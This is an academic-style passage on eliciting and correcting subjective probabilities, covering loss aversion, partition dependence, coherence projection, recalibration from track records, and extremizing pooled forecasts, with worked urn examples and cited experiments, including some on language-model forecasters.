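When calibrating each person is impractical, analysts can use figures for people in general. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) did this for the utilities that decision analysts need to advise someone. An analyst can ask the person which sure amount is as good as a given gamble, or which probability of winning makes a gamble as good as a given sure amount. If people maximized expected utility, both questions would lead to the same utilities, but in practice the results differ systematically.

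One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. On the scale used earlier, £25 is worth five steps of utility to Ben and £81 is worth nine. If he maximized expected utility, a 5/9 chance of £81 would be as good to him as £25 for certain. But suppose he thinks of the £25 as already his and minds losses twice as much as he enjoys gains. He then compares a gain of four steps with a loss of five that feels like ten, and accepts the gamble only if the probability of winning, p, satisfies 4p ≥ 10(1 − p), so p must be at least about 0.71. An analyst who assumed that Ben was maximizing expected utility would conclude that £25 has 71% of the utility of £81 for him, when it has 56%.

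Bleichrodt and colleagues correct such answers using estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting from prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people choose under risk. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between the two types of question. This supports the correction, but both types of question can still give the same wrong figure, and average estimates will not fit everyone.

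Other experimenters in Amsterdam changed the payments instead of correcting the answers. They reasoned that people feel any payment below the guaranteed amount as a loss, and so stay close to one half, the report that guarantees it. They therefore reduced any shortfall from that amount by a factor based on published estimates of loss aversion. They tested this on 183 students, who judged events with known chances. Under the ordinary quadratic score, 40% of reports were exactly one half, when 5% would have been correct, and the average error was 12.9 percentage points. With the largest adjustment, these figures fell to 10% and 7.9 points. Fitting the adjustment to each student's loss aversion did no better than using one adjustment for everyone.

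The adjustment works, but this does not prove that loss aversion caused the problem, because making the worse payment less bad would also counteract uneven weights. In *An Effective and Simple Tool for Measuring Loss Aversion*, L’Haridon, Webb and Zank (2021) used quadratic scores to separate loss aversion from uneven weights and found no loss aversion in the median participant. However, they counted only actual losses of money, while the Amsterdam explanation concerns payments that fall short of what a person expected.

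### Paying in chances of a prize

A different approach is meant to make correction unnecessary. The experimenter gives Ben a probability of 1 − (1 − r)² or 1 − r² of winning a fixed prize of £20, instead of paying him that number of pounds. Since he ends up with either £20 or nothing, the shape of his utility between those amounts no longer matters. His overall chance of winning is the same number as his earlier expected payment in pounds, so it is highest when r equals p. Anyone who prefers a larger chance of £20 to a smaller one should therefore report honestly. This holds even for someone who weights probabilities unevenly, provided they combine the uncertainty about the ball and the prize draw into one overall chance.

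Sonnemans and Offerman cite a 1999 study by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink which suggests that paying people in chances of winning doesn't make them indifferent to risk. But *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) reports evidence that such payment does lead people to act as if their utility were linear when a quadratic score sets the chances. In other experiments, people who received a full explanation of the payment gave more false reports than people who did not, mostly towards the middle of the scale. This suggests that many do not see why honesty maximizes their chance of winning. Simply assuring participants that honest answers are best may work better, but this relies on their trust in the experimenter rather than on the incentive.

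The observer who compared Ben's ticket on blue with a bag of marked discs was using a related design, which finds the known chance that a person considers as good as a bet on the event. This design is easier to understand, but it is less reliable when the event concerns the person's own performance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* reports that people then state probabilities of success 18% higher than they believe, because they like controlling whether they win. At least 68% of what would normally be counted as overconfidence in that experiment was deliberate overreporting. Ben has no such motive with the urn, since he does not influence the draw.

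The experimenter could also pay Ben a flat fee, so that he has no risk to avoid. Sonnemans and Offerman tested this by asking students to estimate how much of a wheel of fortune was blue. The students could first spend time on up to 20 trial spins. Those who received a flat fee worked about as hard and estimated about as well as those paid by the quadratic score. So paying for accuracy may matter little when people have no reason to mislead, but a flat fee does not discourage those who do.

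### Whether there is a belief to recover

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection, that corrections like that of Bleichrodt and colleagues treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist removes the distortion. But psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. The same worry applies to beliefs. If someone looks at a graph of a share price and makes up a number on the spot, there may be no earlier, undistorted number for the correction to recover.

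The objection seems strongest for utilities. Hana might reflect on her aversion to bad results and endorse it, and an analyst who removed it from her answers would be basing advice on preferences she doesn't hold. Bleichrodt and colleagues partly allow for this, because they recommend their correction only when the analyst can't go back to the person and resolve the inconsistencies with them. The uncorrected figure is no more neutral, since it measures utility correctly only if the person maximizes expected utility. When an adviser can't ask again and has to use some figure, the corrected one may still be better.

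For beliefs there is a more direct reply: the correction can treat Hana's caution as a reasonable attitude and still separate it from her credence. The corrected figure also has a meaning that doesn't depend on an inner agent. If she gives the same report for a share price and for a dice roll with an 85% chance, she treats the two alike when she chooses a report, and 0.85 describes that fact. Kothiyal and colleagues similarly regard reported probabilities as facts about choice and any psychological reading of them as an interpretation. The method also doesn't assume that the corrected figures are coherent, so Offerman and colleagues could find that additivity still failed. To call 0.85 her *belief*, we would also need her to give about the same figure under other payments and on other days. An experimenter can test this, and if the figure keeps changing, the objection applies to her.

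Correcting a stated probability for attitudes to risk recovers what a person believes, but it cannot show that the belief is right. The students in Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment watched twenty tosses of a coin that was equally likely to be fair or "false", meaning that each toss repeated the previous result with probability 0.7. They then judged how probable it was that the coin was false. Their reports averaged 60.8%, and correcting for their attitudes to risk changed this to 60.3%, but conditionalizing on the tosses would have given an average of 45.9%. The students were reporting what they believed, but they saw patterns where there were often none.

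## Judgments pulled towards equal probabilities

The way a question divides the possibilities can also distort a stated probability, even when no money depends on the answer. Suppose Jill has seen the seventh ball come out blue and shares Ben's credences for the eighth, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 each for green and red. If asked to divide 100% among blue, green and red, she answers 52, 24 and 24. If asked to divide it between "blue" and "not blue", she answers 57 and 43. Each set of answers adds up to 100%, but she gives green and red a total of 48% when they are listed separately and 43% when they are combined as "not blue". If she bet by these answers, she would pay up to 57p for a £1 bet on blue after the two-way question, and sell it for 52p after the three-way one.

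Psychologists call this partition dependence, and they call the equal share of each listed event (1/3 or 1/2 here) its ignorance prior. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such answers as a weighted average. For one event in a list of k,

stated probability = w/k + (1 − w) × belief,

where w is the weight of the equal share. Jill's w is 0.3, so she gives blue 0.1 + 0.42 on the list of three and 0.15 + 0.42 on the list of two. If the list also split green and red into light and dark shades, blue would be one of five events and she would put it at 0.48. She would then be calling blue less probable than not, although she believes the opposite.

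### Students, experts and the public

Decision analysts often ask an expert for the probability of each event on a list, and they have a lot of freedom in choosing which events to list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, tested how this choice affects the answers. In five studies, people's probabilities were biased towards an equal share for each listed event, both for separate events and for continuous quantities divided into ranges. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little.

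Psychologists had proposed other possible explanations for a similar effect in fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a breakdown. Naming an event may bring it to mind, people may be unsure what a vague category covers, or they may assume that whoever wrote the list had reasons for what it includes. Fox and Clemen found that none of these explanations could fully account for their results. The last explanation would make the effect partly sensible. If Jill knew nothing about the urn, a list from its owner that included orange would be evidence that the urn contained orange balls.

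Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, cites studies that found partition dependence among professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors, restaurant managers and car mechanics. Options traders showed it too, although their choices between gambles with known chances were consistent with expected utility theory. In another experiment, many people offered to pay more for insurance covering hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering it for "any reason", which includes both.

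In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that a change of wording could have this effect even without a list of possibilities. They asked some people how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Across three such questions, with 94 participants, 49% of those who read the wording that suggested many possibilities gave exactly the equal share it suggested, compared with 19% of those who read the wording that suggested two.

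### A larger test

Ding and Feldman (2025, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*) repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They preregistered their plan and randomly assigned each person to one wording for all the questions. The last column of the table gives the w that would produce the difference between the average answers if everyone had exactly the suggested list in mind.

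| Event | Equal share, two-way and many-way wording | Average answer, two-way and many-way wording | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday will be the hottest day of the week | 1/2 and 1/7 | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan will win a lacrosse title contested by seven teams | 1/2 and 1/7 | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price will rise more than those of 29 other companies | 1/2 and 1/30 | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
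| The warmest day of the week will be a weekday | 1/2 and 5/7 | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
| An applicant will be offered a job | 1/2 and 1/10 | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction. In the weekday question, the many-way wording suggests the *larger* share, and it raised the answers, so such wordings don't simply make people give lower numbers. But the evidence for lacrosse is weak, since only one of the two main statistical tests detected a difference, and neither test detected one for IBM. Only the effect on the job question was about as large as in the original study.

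In the replication, the wording had no detectable effect on choices. Participants could choose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. In the original 2003 experiment, which used General Motors instead of IBM, 23% chose the bet under the two-way wording and 11% under the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. This is a weaker test than it looks, because nobody in the replication received the money, whereas the original experimenters paid some participants according to their choices.

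Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful", while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records it as mixed. The difference depends largely on the criterion for success in one of the four studies. The plan required three of the four to succeed. The weekday and job studies clearly did and the choice study did not, so the result depended on the remaining study, which contained the Sunday, lacrosse and IBM questions. The plan didn't specify how many of these three questions had to succeed, and the researchers settled on two after they had seen the results.

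The smaller values of w may also understate the pull, because a question's wording is a weak way to get someone to think in terms of a particular list. About a third of those who read the two-way question about Sunday still answered within five points of 1/7, presumably because everyone knows that a week has seven days. An analyst's printed list gives people less opportunity to substitute a list of their own. The participants received the same fee whatever they answered, so their answers, unlike Ben's cautious reports, can't be a way of avoiding a risky payment.

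### The same formula as a rule and as a bias

With equal priors, we can write Carnap's rule as

probability = [λ/(n + λ)] × 1/k + [n/(n + λ)] × observed frequency.

This is the formula for Jill's answers with w = λ/(n + λ), except that the observed frequency replaces her belief. After seven draws with λ = 3, Ben's w is 3/10, the same as Jill's. His credence in blue is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.6, which already includes a pull towards 1/3. Jill has the same credence, but she applies the pull again when she states it, so her answer is 0.52.

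Someone who knew only the draws and her answer of 0.52 could not detect this. Carnap's rule gives 0.52 for this sample if λ is about 7.3, so Jill might be a slow learner whose reports are unbiased. An observer could tell the difference by changing the list or by letting her see more draws.

Changing the list of possibilities should not change the answers of someone who follows the rule with fixed priors. If blue has a prior of 1/3, then "not blue" has 2/3, and Ben gives blue 0.6 whether the question names two possibilities or three. Carnap's original version is stable only within one fixed language, and its equal shares may be as arbitrary as those from an analyst's list. But a person who keeps to one language has one credence in blue, whereas Jill's answer changes with the question, and her answers would lose her money.

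More draws should reduce the weight of the equal share. After sixty draws, forty of them blue, Ben's w has fallen from 0.3 to 0.05, and he gives blue a probability of 0.65. If Jill shared that credence but kept her w at 0.3, she would answer 0.56 on the list of three. Her answer would never get above 0.57, however many more balls she saw, as long as two thirds of them were blue.

People seem to fall between these two. In 2006 Fox, Rottenstreich and Kelly See found that when people had learned frequencies by observation, their answers fell between the observed frequency and an equal share. The pull towards the equal share was weaker among people who were more confident of what they had learned. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, likewise found that people who are unsure of their answer respond less to the probabilities they are given. In an earlier version of the study, they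 experimentally varied how unsure people were and where the default answer lay. This pull may explain part of the conservatism in Edwards's experiments with poker chips. Someone who answers 0.75 when the correct probability is 0.97 could be giving a weight of 0.47 to one half and the rest to the correct probability.

These findings fit the idea that the equal share matters less as knowledge increases, though they don't show that its weight falls as fast as λ/(n + λ). *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) offers a reason why the weight might fall. In this model of the mind, people estimate a probability by recalling a few examples and combining them with a Dirichlet prior that treats all the events in the question alike. This is Carnap's rule with n as the number of examples recalled. If someone can recall only seven examples, the proportions among them are not completely reliable,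 so some pull towards a prior is reasonable.

The model makes the *size* of the pull look sensible, but it doesn't justify the probability towards which people are pulled. If Jill's prior for blue is 1/3 when she considers three colours, nothing about her memory makes it 1/2 when someone asks about "blue" and "not blue". So the pull is a mistake to the extent that its target changes with how the options are listed, when the list gives her no evidence. It is also a mistake if Jill applies it to a credence that already allows for the small sample.

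Letting people answer with a range doesn't solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the lower and upper probabilities untrained people state also depend on the list of possibilities. Intervals could in principle avoid this partition dependence, as those of the imprecise Dirichlet model do.

Partition dependence is also hard to detect from a person's choices when the events are always listed the same way. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, give conditions on preferences under which a person maximizes expected utility with a separate set of probabilities for each way of listing the events. Such a person can pass every consistency test that uses a single list.

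### Working back to the belief

If Jill's w is the same for both lists, her two answers are enough to recover her belief. The model gives

0.52 = w/3 + (1 − w) × belief,

0.57 = w/2 + (1 − w) × belief.

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one gives 0.05 = w/6, so w is 0.3. Her belief is then (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7, or 0.6.

The calculation magnifies small errors because it multiplies the difference between the answers by six. If Jill had said 0.62 on the list of two, the calculation would have given 0.6 for w and 0.8 for her belief. Rounding to the nearest hundredth has little effect, leaving the belief between 0.59 and 0.62, but many people round to the nearest five or ten per cent.

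A more serious problem is that w may differ between lists. Suleymanov examined data from an experiment by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, in which 308 students judged how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. In this version of the model, people want to stay close to their belief but also to remain noncommittal, and so they state

belief(i)ᵗ/[sum over all listed events j of belief(j)ᵗ].

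An exponent t of 1 means that the students report their beliefs accurately, and 0 means that they give every event the same probability. The table shows the best-fitting exponent for each list, assuming that the students' beliefs matched the true probabilities.

| List of possible numbers of heads | Best-fitting t |
|---|---|
| Each number from 0 to 10 separately | 0.82 |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 2.17 |
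| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.05 |
| One number against all the others | 0.70 |

The students gave nearly equal probabilities on the list of three, but on the list of five their judgments moved away from equality. For that list, the fitted formula gives exactly five heads a probability of about 0.31, when the correct figure is 0.25. No positive w could produce 0.31 from the correct belief. This is partly because the students overestimated the chance of five heads, but the exponent for the list of five was still 1.39 after Suleymanov allowed for that.

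Such differences can make a correction that compares lists of different lengths very inaccurate. Suppose Jill's w is 0.3 on the list of two but 0.6 on the list of three. She would then answer 0.57 and 0.44, and the calculation would give a w of 0.78 and a belief in blue of 0.82, when her actual belief is 0.6.

It seems safer to compare only two-way questions. Suleymanov found that one exponent fitted all eleven of them reasonably well, and recovered the students' beliefs by requiring the probabilities of the eleven numbers to add up to 1. The same method works with the linear model. If Jill judges each colour against the other two, she gives blue 0.57, green 0.29 and red 0.29, which add up to 1.15. Under the model, the total for three colours is 1 + w/2, so w is again 0.3 and her belief in blue is 0.6. The students' recovered beliefs also helped to predict their other answers. For the list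 of eleven numbers, the typical error fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.4, though Suleymanov fitted a new exponent to each list.

Clemen and Ulu's method relies on a property called interior additivity. The linear model shows how such a property can help. Jill would judge the probability of "blue or green", as opposed to red, to be 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. Subtracting her 0.29 for green cancels the 0.15 that both judgments contain and leaves 0.42 for blue. Similar subtractions leave 0.14 each for green and red. These three numbers add up to 0.7, so dividing each by 0.7 gives probabilities of 0.6 for blue and 0.2 each for green and red. Clemen and Ulu present preliminary evidence that their own method reduces partition dependence.

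All of these two-way corrections assume that the underlying beliefs are coherent, so they cannot detect incoherent beliefs. Cara's credences of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.22 add up to 1.11. The method would attribute the excess to a w of 0.22 and change her 0.67 to 0.72, even if she really believed 0.67. It can also give a nearly correct answer when the equal share did not cause the error. Ben shaded his reports to 0.542, 0.282 and 0.282 out of caution, and the method puts blue at 0.55, very close to his credence of 5/9.

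Asking one person several related questions is also a problem, because earlier answers influence later ones. If Jill's answer on the list of two gave one-fifth weight to her earlier answer of 0.52, she would say 0.56 instead of 0.57, and comparing the two lists would put her belief at 0.58. Giving each list to a different group of people avoids this, but then the correction recovers only an average belief, and only if the groups are alike.

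Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model each answer as a weighted average of the expert's own probability, an equal share of the probability and two anchors taken from earlier answers. They estimated the weights from two sets of experts' questionnaire answers, and found that the order of the questions, and whether they appeared on the same page, could affect the amount of bias. Careful questionnaire design did not remove the anchoring, so they recommend using the model to suggest corrections afterwards. These corrections require enough answers to estimate all the weights, and they assume that the model includes every important influence on the answers.

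## Repairing judgments by coherence and by track record

An analyst has to know what distorted a judgment to correct it for caution or for the way a question divides the possibilities. Without knowing the cause, the analyst can still adjust a person's probabilities to obey the laws of probability, or check how often the person's earlier forecasts came true and adjust new ones to match.

### The nearest coherent credences

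Suppose Kim's credence that the next ball will be blue is 0.7, and her credence that it won't be is 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4. This lowers her total quadratic penalty by 0.02, whatever the ball's colour.

| Next ball | Penalty for 0.7 and 0.5 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Not blue | 0.74 | 0.72 |

To see why, plot Kim's pair as a point on a graph, with her credence in blue on one axis and in "not blue" on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of the line are the two possible truths. The shortest path from Kim's point meets this line at a right angle, at (0.6, 0.4). Her point, the repaired point and either end of the line therefore form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras' theorem

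(stated to truth)² = (stated to repaired)² + (repaired to truth)².

Squared distance from the truth is the quadratic penalty, so the repair lowers the penalty by 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, at both ends.

Mathematicians call this operation projection. With three colours, the coherent credences form a triangle whose corners are the three possible truths. For larger sets of related events, they form a many-sided solid. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the faces of this solid. If the nearest point is on the boundary of the shape, the penalty can fall by more than the squared distance. For example, credences of 0.9 in blue, 0.4 in green and 0.02 in red project to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The penalty falls by 0.045 if the ball is blue or green, and by 0.305 if it is red. But the repair also reduces the credence in red to zero, and conditionalizing on later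 evidence could not raise it.

Dividing credences by their total, unlike projecting them, can increase the penalty. Cara's credences of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.22 add up to 1.11. Dividing each by 1.11 gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and if the ball is blue, her penalty rises from 0.206 to 0.236. Projection gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.18, and lowers her penalty by 0.004 whatever the ball's colour.

The guarantee covers only the total error across Kim's credences. If the ball is blue, the repair moves her credence in blue away from the truth, from 0.7 to 0.6, and only the improvement in her other credence makes up for it. Someone who uses her judgments only to bet on blue may therefore do worse after the repair.

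The guarantee also depends on the measure of error. With a logarithmic penalty, the matching repair averages the judgments as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This makes almost no difference for Kim. But if someone gave 0.99 to an event and 0.2 to its negation, projection would put the event at 0.895 and the logarithmic repair would put it at 0.952.

Neither repair helps a person who is coherent but wrong. Suppose Lou gives many events a credence of 0.9 and their negations 0.1, but only 60% of the events happen. His credences already lie on the line, so projection does not change them. His average penalty for each pair is 0.66, and credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have reduced it to 0.48. That reduction of 0.18 is nine times the reduction Kim gets from projection.

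### Tests of coherence repair

Fifty British intelligence analysts took part in a test of projection. They read about a detainee from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common each of 12 attributes (such as speaking a certain language) was in each tribe, and which of these attributes the detainee had. They then judged the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe. If the attributes are independent within each tribe, the correct answers are 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

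Half the analysts had just been trained in a standard intelligence method for comparing hypotheses, and they used it for this task. Their four probabilities added up to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the other analysts. But when the analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, both groups' totals were close to 1. Projecting the four probabilities onto coherent ones reduced the average absolute error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15.

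Much of this gain required no knowledge of the tribes. Projection also reduced the average error of randomly drawn numbers by a similar proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Four probabilities that add up to well over 1 are too high on average, and projection corrects that even if the numbers are random. But it can't improve the ranking of the tribes, because it subtracts the same amount from each probability unless one of them reaches zero. Averaging the repaired judgments of all fifty analysts reduced the error to 0.09 and also improved the ranking, which averaging random numbers did not do.

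Incoherence can also help an analyst decide how much weight to give each member of a group. One formula gives a person the weight

e^(−βd),

where d is the distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent set and β determines how heavily to penalize incoherence. With β = 10, Cara gets a weight of 0.53 and Ben gets 1. Dora also gets 1, although she never learns from the draws.

In the test with intelligence analysts, such weights did slightly worse than equal ones. They worked better on a much larger set of nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from some 16,000 people. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than coherent adjustment without weights did.

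Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the answers of 58 students to questions on 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, the students judged four related statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In simulated groups, weighting judgments by their coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting them equally.

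The weights helped more when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Collins and colleagues explain that students who know the answer stay coherent without trying, whereas students who are guessing would have to remember what they said sixty questions earlier. But someone who is sure of a wrong answer is also coherent. Weights based on a student's coherence on *other* topics helped very little, so coherence seems to indicate knowledge of the particular topic more than good judgment in general.

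Tests on language models show that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treated a model's forecasts for a question and its negation as betting prices, and replaced them with the consistent pair that would guarantee the largest profit against them. Repeating this four times with GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of clear violations from 43% to 9%, but raised the quadratic penalty on the original questions from 0.185 to 0.201. Similar repairs based on paraphrases or related evidence lowered the penalty slightly, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy. These results are compatible with the geometry, which doesn't guarantee an improvement on the original question alone. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got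 better results with GPT-5.1. Projection lowered the penalty by 2.8%, and a second model that also read the reasoning behind related forecasts lowered it by 9.3% while removing most of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the second model lowered the penalty by only 2.7%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found that the more coherent of 15 models also tended to be more accurate, but they point out that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

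### Reading a forecast by its record

The other remedy, recalibration, would help Lou. It replaces a stated probability with how often earlier events given the same probability happened. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give the example of a meteorologist who puts the probability of rain at 2/3 on many days, only half of which turn out wet. The forecasts are still useful to anyone who reads this meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2. In Ben's 81 urns, the third ball was blue in 14 of the 18 cases where he had said 0.6, so his 0.6 becomes 0.78.

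Unlike projection, recalibration doesn't guarantee an improvement for the next event. It would have lowered Ben's average penalty on those 18 forecasts by 0.03, but new urns may differ. Changing his 0.6 to 0.78 helps only if the share of blue in the new cases is above 0.69, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

Eighteen forecasts are also a small sample. Taking 14/18 as the new probability applies the straight rule to Ben's record, which again risks premature certainty. If Lou had said 0.9 only once and the event had not happened, the straight rule would change his next 0.9 to 0.

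Carnap's rule avoids this. The two kinds of observation are now "the event happened" and "it didn't", and the stated probability f can serve as the prior for the first. If h of n earlier events at that level happened, the recalibrated probability is

(h + λf)/(n + λ).

Here λ is the number of past forecasts to which the analyst gives the same weight as the forecaster's own number. With λ = 10, Ben's 0.6 becomes (14 + 6)/(18 + 10), or 0.71, and Lou's 0.9 becomes 9/11, or 0.82, after his single failure. Laplace's rule, a common alternative, adds one success and one failure to the record at each level.

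| Ben's forecast | Blue in earlier cases | Straight rule | Carnap's rule, with Ben's forecast as prior and λ = 10 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 of 45 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 8 of 18 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 14 of 18 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Carnap's rule has the same limitations here as it has for the urn. It ignores the order in which the forecasts were made, which is a mistake if the forecaster has been improving. It also treats each probability level separately, so a long record of forecasts at 0.6 has no effect on how an analyst interprets a forecast of 0.65. Analysts often avoid this second problem by fitting a smooth curve through all the levels.

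It is better to keep a record for each pair of forecasts than to recalibrate each number separately and project the results. Ben's curve turns 0.6 for blue and 0.4 for "not blue" into 0.78 and 0.44, which add up to more than 1. Projection would change them to 0.67 and 0.33. But the 0.44 comes from urns where he gave *blue* 0.4. In the 18 cases where he gave "not blue" 0.4, "not blue" was correct four times, or 22% of the time. The record for the pair therefore gives 0.78 and 0.22, which add up to 1 without projection.

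Recalibration depends on records, which intelligence agencies have not always kept. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes how an American forecasting competition grew out of a National Academy of Sciences report that called for systematic tracking of analysts' forecasts. Across more than 2,000 forecasts, intelligence analysts were underconfident, whereas Lou was overconfident. Moving such underconfident forecasts closer to 0 or 1 can remove much of the bias.

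Tournaments have also tested whether training can improve people's forecasts before any recalibration. Over four years of geopolitical tournaments, training that took less than an hour improved quadratic scores by 6 to 11%, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large tournament also did better than others on tests of coherence. An analyst can still recalibrate the forecasts of people who have been trained, but needs a record of forecasts they made after the training.

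### Making pooled forecasts more extreme

The average of a group's forecasts is often too close to one half even if each member is well calibrated. Suppose two people with Ben's prior each see a different set of six draws from the same urn, four of them blue. Each gives blue a probability of 5/9, and so does their average. But together they have seen eight blue balls in twelve draws, which justifies 0.6. With ten such people, the right figure is 41/63, or 0.65. If all ten had watched the same six draws, the right figure would still be 5/9. The right adjustment to the average therefore depends on how much of the evidence the members share.

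Random error also pulls averages towards the middle, because a forecast near 1 has more room to be too low than too high. Suppose everyone's credence is 0.95, but half the group overstate the log-odds by 1.5 and the other half understate them by as much. The two halves report 0.99 and 0.81, which average 0.90.

Analysts can correct for both effects by making the average p more extreme, for instance with the formula

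pᵃ/[pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.84. That is exactly right for two people who started from even odds, have independent evidence and both say 0.7, since their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9. For other groups, analysts can choose the a that would have worked best on the group's past forecasts, and so recalibrate the group as they would a single person.

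The formula always moves the average away from one half, which is sometimes the wrong direction. Suppose two people with Ben's prior of 1/3 for blue each see a separate pair of draws, with one blue in each pair. Each now gives blue a probability of 0.4. All four draws together would justify 3/7, or 0.43, but the formula with a = 2 lowers 0.4 to 0.31. Their evidence raised the probability of blue but left it below one half, so the average should move away from their prior of 1/3.

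### Judgments as data

Lindley and colleagues' framework covers all these corrections. In it, an observer treats a person's stated probabilities as data, much as a surveyor treats measured angles that are slightly inconsistent. The observer can use the data to estimate what the person believes or to judge what will happen.

Suppose someone assigns probability 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its negation. If an observer expects normally distributed errors of about the same size in both statements and has no strong opinion about the person's beliefs, the best estimate of those beliefs is 0.65 and 0.35. Projection gives the same answer because, with such errors, the most probable beliefs are those that minimize the sum of the squared corrections. Projection therefore estimates what the person believes, and those beliefs may be wrong.

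The observer should correct less precise answers more than precise ones. In one example, a man gave probabilities for five categories of causes of his own death, and they added up to 0.83 instead of 1. Equal corrections would add 0.034 to each. But he also gave a range for each answer, so the observer could put more of the correction on the answers with the widest ranges.

An observer who wants to predict the event also has to consider how good the person is at judging such things. Suppose the observer initially gives the event a probability of 0.5. Given the person's skill, the observer expects the stated log-odds to be normally distributed with variance 1.25, and with mean +1 if the event is going to happen and −1 if it isn't. The ratio of the two densities at q is e^(2q/1.25), so the observer multiplies their odds by this factor when the person states log-odds of q. A stated probability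 of 0.67 has log-odds of 0.7, which gives the observer log-odds of 1.12, or a probability of 0.75.

This result is more extreme than the stated probability because the observer expects the person to be cautious. Lindley and colleagues also describe a meteorologist who always says 0.6 before rain and 0.4 before dry weather. An observer who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6. In a similar calculation with more precise statements, the observer hears 0.6 and 0.3 and reaches a probability of 0.77, well above 0.65, the estimate of the person's own belief.

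Recalibration and the correction of pooled forecasts also treat judgments as data. In recalibration, the observer uses the track record to learn what a statement of 0.9 indicates. With pooled forecasts, the observer conditions on several statements and must consider how much evidence they share. *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that, in its model, someone who consults a calibrated expert about an unknown quantity should multiply their own prior probabilities by the expert's. But if both sets of probabilities rest on the same evidence, multiplying them counts that evidence twice. For example, an observer who has Ben's prior and has seen the same six draws learns nothing from his probability of 5/9.

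An observer can also get more data by asking related questions. Someone might put the probability of an energy crisis at 0.7, but also put it at 0.5 if a new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, with an even chance of its arrival. The last three answers imply 0.65. If the chance of the new technology is known and the errors in the other answers are independent and equally large, the best estimate is 0.67, which is three times as precise as the direct answer. But the same thoughts probably influence all the answers. If their errors have correlations of 0.5, the best estimate is only 1.5 times as precise as the direct answer.

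### Correcting one's own judgments

Kim can repair her credences of 0.7 in blue and 0.5 in "not blue" without a theory of how she formed them. Changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 will lower her total penalty whatever the colour of the next ball, so she has a reason to give up her present pair. She has less reason to choose exactly 0.6, because any credence in blue from 0.588 to 0.608, paired with its complement, also guarantees an improvement. And if she thought hard about blue but only guessed about "not blue", she might reasonably keep 0.7 and change the 0.5 to 0.3, although her total penalty would then rise if the ball weren't blue.

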